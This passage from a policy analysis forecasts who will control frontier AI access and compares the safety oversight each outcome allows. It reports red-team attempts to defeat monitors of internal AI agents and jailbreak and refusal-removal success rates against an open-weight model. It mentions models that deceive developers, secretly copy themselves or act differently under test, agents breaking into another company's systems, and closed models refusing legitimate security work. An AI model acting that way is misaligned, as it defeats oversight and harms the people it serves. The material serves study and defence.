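|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack stops an essential service for days, and investigators trace it to a widely available model | 0 | +13 | −4 | −9 |
| No such attack by the end of 2028 | 0 | −7 | +2 | +5 |
| Congress lets an agency block releases and sets no deadline for its decisions | −1 | +12 | −3 | −8 |
| Congress gives refused customers an appeal to a regulator or court, covering near-frontier models at a controlled price | −6 | −5 | +50 | −39 |
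| Publishers under two governments stay within six months of the frontier for a whole year | −3 | −3 | +18 | −12 |
| No Chinese company releases near-frontier weights for nine months | +2 | +2 | −9 | +5 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each keep a disclosed model from general sale for more than six months | +15 | +5 | −2 | −18 |
| The government buys non-voting shares in a developer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

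The first two rows have to balance. If an attack has a 35% chance of happening and would raise the probability of state enclosure by 13 points, the absence of an attack has to lower it by about seven, or the original 17% was wrong. People tend to raise their estimates after every alarming event but forget to lower them after quiet years.

Nonvoting shares get a row of zeros because they would not change who may use a model. Speeches deserve almost as little weight. The R Street Institute's Adam Thierer argues that every major communications revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control. In the United States, postmasters general and presidents called for a government telegraph for about seventy years, but the bills failed. A committee vote on a bill with sponsors from both parties would be stronger evidence than any number of announcements.

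### Are such forecasts worth anything?

A sceptic could say that the calculation only looks objective. It derives a rate from two exits in three poorly matched histories, multiplies it by four because that seems about right, and then adjusts the result by judgement. The adjustments to the middle happen to cancel, so its 60% is the same as the starting figure. Another author could start from the same table with a factor of seven, give the security evidence more weight and conclude that state enclosure is the most likely outcome, and the historical record would be consistent with both forecasts.

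The science office distinguishes risk from uncertainty and holds that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve uncertainty. It offers scenarios instead, so that officials can check whether a policy would work in several possible futures. Also, because 2030 will happen only once, the outcome can't show whether 60% was a good estimate.

Much of this is correct, which is why the ranges are wide. But officials who choose between policies act on some view of what is likely, and a view without numbers is harder to correct. The AI Futures Project could tell that it had misjudged the gap between companies because it had written down an estimate of three to nine months. Forecasters who thought *AI 2027* far-fetched in 2025 could also say specifically where they had been wrong, and FutureSearch reported a year later that many of the scenario's predictions had come close.

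Forecasts about AI have sometimes been usefully accurate when the result could be measured. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey whose respondents expected the best model to score 88% on a well-known programming test by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the leading companies' revenues by about half. Both quantities were following a trend, which political decisions seldom do, so this record is little help in judging forecasts of whether Congress will pass a law.

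The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, can be used to check these estimates at the end of 2030. It adds up the squared differences between each probability and what happened, counted as 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. Giving each of the four outcomes 25% would score 0.75 whatever happened. The estimates above would score 0.22 if the unstable middle continues and between 1.08 and 1.26 if it does not, which is considerably worse than the score for equal probabilities.

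The intermediate estimates can be checked by the end of 2028, when it will be clear whether the attack with a 35% chance has happened and whether Chinese companies are still publishing near-frontier weights. The order of the outcomes is more reliable than the exact probabilities, with the unstable middle most likely and private enclosure least likely. However, the two-point gap between state enclosure and public access is too small to be meaningful.

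## What happens to safety oversight if frontier models are enclosed?

Enclosure would also make it harder for outsiders to find out that a model is dangerous. Safety oversight means the ability of people outside a model's developer to inspect the model, learn of its dangers, and have it changed or stopped. Anyone can test a model on general sale, at least through its answers. Amazon researchers could use Fable 5, which is how they found the weakness that led to its shutdown in June 2026. If a company or ministry keeps a model in-house, outsiders can examine it only if the owner or the law allows it.

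### Internal deployment

Developers use new models before their customers do, which researchers call internal deployment. Staff have unreleased models write code, run experiments and test other models, often with access to the company's own systems. Under private enclosure, the strongest models could be used only internally.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, described two main dangers of companies using their own models internally. A company could use its models to speed up its research and gain far more power than outsiders realised, or a model with goals its developers did not intend could exploit its position inside the company. Apollo proposed that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, set up a body to oversee it, and share selected information with governments.

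Most safety checks have been tied to release. The developer publishes a safety report at launch, and outside testers see the finished model shortly before then. If a company starts using a model internally in January and releases it in July, a test in June comes five months late. If the company never releases the model, nobody outside tests it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives other reasons why late tests miss problems. A misaligned model could secretly run copies of itself inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor, long before launch. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testers can't learn about these by questioning the finished model. Models can sometimes tell they are being tested and may behave better as a result. The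 group's main example is an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, a problem that arose much earlier in development than outside testers usually saw a model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed his own company to doing so. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

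Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes an arrangement the company had started with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Six METR staff received company computers, desks and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and weaker publication rights.

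A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, as it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees tell it |
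| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), then its monitoring | First phase covers one training run |
| Transluce (six weeks) | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The limit on what Transluce can publish matters most for enclosure. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff will see at least one internal-only model but can publish only about released ones. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If OpenAI stopped releasing its best models and kept this rule, the committee might learn that one of them was dangerous, but Transluce could not publish that finding.

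Critics think OpenAI has already fallen short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complaining that assessors could not read the company's internal messages and that few could talk freely to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that they had much less access than an employee.

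The dispute got worse in early December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo could complain publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits on its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes that right as essential. The right lets readers know how little an evaluator saw, but doesn't give the evaluator any more access.

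Even short visits have found problems. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which visitors tried to defeat the systems that monitor the companies' internal AI agents. Both found new vulnerabilities. When the OpenAI exercise began, the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a gap nobody could have discovered by testing a released model. It has since started to monitor the runs of its most capable models.

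### What METR found at Anthropic

METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for internal deployment because a company that uses its models to help build their successors can advance faster than outsiders expect, even if it sells nothing new.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

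METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of a general index of model ability, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

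METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace doubled, Anthropic would still have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw signs that this might come soon.

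The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen, so readers know what kinds are missing.

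Anthropic's reason for redacting is plausible, since a rival could use details of how the company improved its training methods. But the same reason would justify redacting almost any good evidence about accelerating research, and it gets stronger as the research goes faster. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities work.

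The clearest benefit of METR's access came from comparing Anthropic's public and private statements. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

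METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The review may have influenced Anthropic, but Anthropic alone decided whether it had met the threshold and how to respond.

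### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee. American bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank must show examiners its books, and the examiners' agencies can order changes, remove executives and close the bank. Examiners can also find fault without losing their access, whereas METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

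Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic's research had talked to the company about a job and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Federal law bars senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave their agency, from taking a job at a bank they had been examining.

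Gyges is right that METR has no power over Anthropic, but social ties haven't kept METR quiet. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and too vague. The public also sees more of METR's findings than of a bank examiner's, because bank ratings and most supervisory findings are confidential.

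Supervisors don't always use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. Depositors did not know about the findings. A supervisor for frontier AI would need a bank examiner's powers and METR's freedom to publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence a company's decisions.

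### The law on unreleased models

Some laws apply to internal deployment, but none of the main ones lets an official stop it.

| Law | Duties for a model that stays inside the company | Who is told |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and report serious safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with a shorter deadline for incidents | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
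| EU AI Act | Few, since most duties begin when a model reaches the European market | The European Commission |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that covers internal use of their models. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of the catastrophic risk from that use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

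The state relies on companies' own reports because SB 53 does not provide for inspections. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The more detailed public report on each model is due only on release, so an enclosed model would not need one. Officials can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies that spend billions on training. Whistleblower protections may matter more, because employees would probably be the first to notice a serious problem.

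New York's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have stopped developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. Under the AI Act, the EU can restrict a model or recall it from the market, and the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. But the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and its preamble exempts purely internal use that is not essential to a product or service for others. A company that used an enclosed model to write the code for its products might have trouble proving that it qualified for the internal-use exemption.

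Congress has not overridden any of these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. The Senate draft from September 2026 would override state AI laws if it passed. Congress could also strengthen oversight of internal deployment. The proposed SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, with a right to be there that METR lacks.

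For now, a private developer that withholds its best model decides which outsiders can examine it. The export directive of June 2026 applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. A similar order could disrupt a company's internal use of a model, but American staff could keep using it. Only the company's managers and directors clearly have the authority to stop internal use.

### If the state encloses the models

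A state could enclose frontier AI by running its own laboratory or by restricting a private company to users that officials approve. Either would probably improve security. Intelligence agencies know more than most companies about foreign spies, and a government can vet staff and guard data centres. Every outside evaluator is also another target for attackers. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

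The state would also have clear authority to stop work on a model it ran. An official who learned of a dangerous flaw could order every copy shut down without relying on a disputed reading of export law. The government could see the evidence that Anthropic redacted, compare it with other laboratories' results, and share warnings among the laboratories.

Most outside checks would disappear. The EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and American states generally cannot regulate federal agencies. Independent researchers could not repeat a test without clearance, and a cleared evaluator who disagreed with the official conclusions might commit a crime by publicly explaining why. Nuclear secrecy failed to keep bomb designs from the Soviet Union, but it did hide dangers from Americans. In December 1949 the Hanford plutonium plant deliberately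 released radioactive iodine over eastern Washington State to help the military learn to detect Soviet plants, and people living downwind did not find out until 1986.

Overseers working in secret can also approve programmes that would not survive public argument. From 2006 a special court repeatedly authorised the National Security Agency to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congressional intelligence committees knew about the programme, but they and the court heard almost nobody argue against it. Less than two years after a leak made the programme public in 2013, a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not allow it, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

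The state would also be judging its own work. A government that built a model to get ahead of China would have strong reasons to use it, and the officials responsible for safety would answer to the same president as those who wanted to deploy it. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear reactors and regulated their safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate body. An AI programme could have a separate safety agency from the start, but an agency that reported only in secret would have few allies if the president overruled it.

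### Are fewer developers easier to supervise?

The best safety argument for enclosure is that officials could watch one or two developers more closely than eight. There would be fewer places to steal weights from, and agreements to slow down would be easier to make and check. A developer well ahead of its rivals could also delay a model with less risk of being overtaken.

The saving in labour would be small. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it four times a year at eight developers would take roughly 20 people working full time. METR alone raised $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, enough to pay such a team for several years. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but this shortage limits oversight less than companies' restrictions on what evaluators can see and publish.

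Having fewer developers would make that problem worse. An evaluator who offends one of eight companies can still work with the other seven, but would have no one left to evaluate if there were only one developer. Rivalry also helped evaluators get inside the companies, since Altman made his promise after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators.

Evaluators also learn from comparing companies. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been understated, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Without access to rival models, METR could not have checked the higher figure this way.

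The argument for having fewer developers is stronger when applied to racing and theft, because both risks depend on how many organisations have the technology. Security would probably improve under a single state programme, but a race could continue as long as China had its own. The few people who ran such a programme would also decide whether anyone else could check it.

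## What happens to safety oversight if access is public or keeps changing?

Once a model's weights are public, its owner can no longer choose who examines it. Z.ai reported no results from hacking tests when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre for AI, ran the tests itself and did not need Z.ai's permission. It concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release, though the best closed American models were well ahead. Z.ai could not redact these findings.

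### What outsiders gain and lose

Someone who holds a model's weights can record its intermediate computations, alter them and see how the answer changes, whereas customers of a hosted model see only the answers. Holding the weights also lets a laboratory repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. A company may change or retire a hosted model before anyone has checked an earlier finding.

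Open weights also make people less dependent on the developer, which mattered to Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that questions about the attack triggered closed models' security filters, so Hugging Face analysed the attack with an open model. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* identifies that model as GLM-5.2 and reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a software team's own security requests.

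The main loss is the developer's ability to monitor use. The developer of a hosted model can screen requests, close accounts and review its logs. Anthropic (2026) could detect and report misuse of Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026 because the requests had passed through its servers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe compares using hosted models to hiding in a panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching. He thinks this exposure kept many attackers away from hosted models. GLM-5.2 gave attackers a capable model they could use without being monitored.

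Published weights are also harder to correct or recall. A developer that finds a flaw can release a better version, but nobody has to install it, and an attacker would keep the old one. Many people will use large open models through hosting companies, which can log and filter requests. But a user refused by one host can try another or rent hardware to run the model.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

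Much of the argument about open weights in late 2026 concerned Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai launched it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing because the model had become much better at exploiting software flaws. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open source developers should have advanced defensive tools, which a few closed-model companies otherwise controlled.

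On 29 September, Anthropic published an analysis by Fasano and colleagues, who wrote that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes their tests. In one, the models had to build a complete attack on a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. In another, with 100 tasks from open source projects, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. The small differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance, so the results support Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 was roughly as good at this work as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld in April.

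Fasano and colleagues also tried to get past GLM-5.3's refusals in a simulated setting, making 50 attempts with each of three methods. A false cover story worked 64% of the time, but it failed against Claude. The other two methods, which need more control over a model than Anthropic gives its customers, worked 92% and 100% of the time. Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3's weights cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing and did not lower the model's scores on science questions. Other people put altered versions online within days of the model's release.

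CAISI had published an assessment on 17 September that put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models. On the Chrome test, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American model scored 100%. These percentages differ greatly from Anthropic's because CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave partial credit. The two assessments' conclusions are much closer, since Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3.

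Critics pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest. Vonk notes that Anthropic does not publish its own weights, that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and that the analysis ends with a request for governments to test the model's successors. Lawfare repeats a claim by an Axios source close to the Trump administration that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Supporters of open models have commercial interests too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is among the best-known advocates of American open models, and Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them.

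Anthropic's interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, and there is some. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 and found that it could carry out multistage attacks. In separate tests, the model broke its instructions. Researchers at Epoch AI used it to attack a web browser without setting off any provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's own. Anthropic was therefore probably right about the model's abilities and its weak protections.

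It is less clear whether the release did much harm. In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that an open-weight Mythos in April would have caused more incidents but no sudden change in risk. He noted that predictions of crippling attacks could be disproved, and that little had visibly changed a month after Z.ai released the weights. A rush of critical software flaws, which people called "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software.

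The events of the autumn don't settle the question. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists more than a dozen recent breaches, outages and serious flaws, including a theft of $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. But a list of breaches doesn't show which tools the attackers used, and a rise in reported flaws may mean that defenders are finding more of them. The evidence that attackers use open tools at all is better. In August, Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

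### Does the lag give defenders time?

If open models trail closed ones by several months, defenders can use the closed models to repair software before attackers get equally good ones. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so this head start lasted about 20 weeks. Anthropic's partners found thousands of serious flaws in that time.

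Finding a flaw protects no one until the software's developer fixes it and users install the fix. The head start also helped only the organisations that Anthropic had let in. Joshua Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that AI developers should offer their best hacking models widely, with monitoring and quick responses to abuse, because defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack. On this view, an AI developer that admits few defenders wastes most of the head start.

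When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the change appears in the public code before it reaches users. An attacker can use the fix to work out the flaw and attack users who still have the old version. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this on its own. After they had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and trials, about $1,000 of computing was enough for a successful attack on each of the six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks would have copied a file from the computer of anyone who visited the attacker's web page. Attempts were limited to 48 hours, and the quickest took 12.

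The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. GLM-5.3's similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending.

A head start of 20 weeks lets defenders clear a backlog of old flaws, but each new Firefox fix gives attackers another opening until it ships in an update. Mozilla now releases an update every week. If fixes appear evenly through the week and each goes out in the next update, an attacker who needs two days to build an attack can use it for an average of 1.8 days before the update arrives. With two updates a week, the average falls to about eight hours. The real figures are worse because some fixes wait longer than one update and many users install updates late, but Mozilla's schedule still makes a large difference. Ament and colleagues also recommend keeping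 fixes private until they are ready to go out.

The lag therefore most helps organisations that use it to speed up their repairs permanently, and does much less for a hospital whose equipment nobody updates. The lag may also be shorter than the figures for newly released models suggest, because people can keep training published weights. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by further training GLM-5.2, and Saxe warns that attackers could train open models specifically for hacking.

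### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Training a model to refuse a request leaves its knowledge of the subject in place, which is why outsiders can remove refusals so easily. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from learning dangerous material at all. They used a program to scan the training text for terms that often appear in writing about biological threats. In the less selective version, which used less computing, they dropped every document with two or more such terms, about 8.4% of the main training set. In the more selective version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

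They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. To measure dangerous knowledge without publishing any, they used multiple-choice questions on related biology. The unfiltered model got about half of them right, while random guessing would get a quarter. The filtered models did much worse on these questions but just as well on unrelated subjects.

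Next, O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The protection still worked after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, whereas outsiders could usually undo earlier protections within a few hundred steps.

The method has limits. Those 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the original training text, and a government could afford far more. A filtered model could still use dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried survived an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. The models were also small, and a frontier model might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science. *Media Monitor* reports that a 2026 preprint found no current approach that withstands every kind of tampering.

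Filtering training data probably works better against biological misuse than against hacking. Few people need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, but the skills that let a model attack software are largely the ones that let it write and repair software. Developers also have to filter before training, so a government worried about published weights cannot add this protection later.

### A public model and its supervisor

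A government that ran a model on its own servers could log requests, correct the model for everyone at once and switch it off. But a cheap public service would probably use published weights, and then the government could switch off only its own copy.

If access were public, the state would both supply AI and oversee its safety. A minister who had promised voters a free AI service would have a reason to play down a flaw that required shutting it down for a month. In the United States, if the Commerce Department ran the service, CAISI would be testing its own department's product.

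Congress dealt with a similar conflict in accident investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board began as part of the Transportation Department, whose own agencies it often had to criticise. Congress made it fully independent in 1975. The board can publish its findings without the department's approval, and the transportation secretary must answer its recommendations within 90 days. However, the board can't order changes.

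An AI supervisor would need to be as independent as the board but more powerful, because a dangerous model could do serious damage within 90 days. It would need a budget that the operating department did not control, and a head whom ministers could not dismiss for an unwelcome finding. Its staff would need direct access to the weights, the logs and the people running the service. It would also need the power to suspend the model at once, subject to a quick appeal to a court. Finally, it would need its own experts, who are scarce and expensive.

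The logs help a supervisor detect misuse, but they would also give the state a record of what millions of citizens had asked. The operator could delete the logs after a fixed period and give the supervisor samples without names. A law could require the police to get a warrant for anything more.

A private supplier with a duty to serve everyone would already have some of this separation, since the company would run the model and a regulator would supervise it. The duty would need an exception for safety suspensions, or the company might have to keep selling a model it knew to be dangerous.

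### Sudden orders and the incentives they create

American officials overseeing a hosted model can ask for a voluntary review, which cannot block a release, or they can issue an emergency order like the one against Fable 5 in June 2026. They have no obvious legal way to require, for example, that a company fix a flaw within two weeks while customers keep using the model.

The June order may discourage companies from reporting flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer finds a weakness in its own model. If it tells the government, it faces a 20% chance of a 19-day shutdown, an expected loss of 3.8 days' sales. If it says nothing, it faces a 10% chance that officials find out anyway and shut the model down for 30 days, an expected loss of 3 days' sales, so it does slightly better by staying silent. Reporting would become the better choice if the chance of discovery rose to 20%,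 because the expected loss from silence would then be 6 days' sales. It would also become the better choice if the government promised to limit shutdowns over self-reported flaws to 10 days, because the expected loss from reporting would fall to 2 days' sales.

Government testers and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI make it more likely that safety problems will be discovered. American aviation offers a model for encouraging honest reports. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA generally avoid penalties for it. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, suggests that Congress could require incident reports after faulty test environments let AI models reach real systems. Companies would report more candidly under such a law if an honest report did not put the whole product at risk.

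The order could also encourage reporting. Officials acted immediately on Amazon's findings about Fable 5, so other researchers have reason to think officials will listen to them. Companies that fear another shutdown have a reason to look for weaknesses before outsiders find them. But rivals also have a reason to report trivial flaws in each other's models, and officials who can't tell which flaws matter might act on them. Officials acted on a trivial flaw in June if Anthropic was right that much weaker models could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do.

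The effect on safeguards is mixed too. Without the order, Anthropic might not have trained its new classifier within weeks. But the letter set no standard to meet, so a developer is safest blocking anything that resembles the last complaint, which annoys legitimate users and may miss worse problems. Approved American organisations also got Mythos 5 back before anyone could use Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. A developer could reasonably conclude that a short customer list protects it better than a strong classifier, and so have less reason to improve the safeguards that make general sale possible.

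Customers also learned that a hosted model could become unavailable overnight. GLM-5.2 came out within days of the order, when the AI world was still reeling from the restriction, according to Lambert's *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (2026). Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 could match Claude Opus 4.8 at long, independent tasks. A company that wanted insurance against another shutdown now had a good model that nobody could recall. If many companies chose it, each emergency order would shrink the share of AI use that the next order could reach.

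One shutdown of less than three weeks seems so far to have driven away few paying customers, since the leading closed providers had a larger share of American companies' spending on models in September than in 2025. Some customers may keep a downloaded model only as a backup. A second shutdown might drive many away.

There is also a case for keeping emergency powers, because officials cannot foresee every danger. The June order stopped a model worldwide within hours, which no statute had provided for. A law could keep that power and reduce its side effects by requiring officials to show the company their evidence, limit the order to the dangerous function where possible, and review it within days.

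### The outcomes compared

| Outcome | Inspection by outsiders | Early warning | Correction | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private enclosure | Evaluators whom the company admits | Company reports, with some required by state law | The company can change every copy | The company; officials have no clear power over internal use |
| State enclosure | Officials and cleared experts | Good within government, poor for the public | The state, probably in secret | The state, at once |
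| Public, through open weights | Anyone with the skill and hardware | Good on abilities, poor on misuse | The developer can publish a new version, which nobody has to install | Nobody, once people have downloaded the weights |
| Public, through a state service | Strong only if the supervisor is independent | Logs show misuse, at some cost to privacy | The operator, for all its users at once | The operator, and the supervisor if the law allows |
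| Public, through a duty to serve | The regulator, and customers through the model's answers | Company logs and customers' complaints | The company, under the regulator's orders | The company or regulator, if the law allows safety suspensions |
| Unstable middle | Customers through the answers, and admitted evaluators in more depth | Mostly voluntary, and weaker if reports lead to shutdowns | The company, quickly | The company, or the government through disputed emergency orders |
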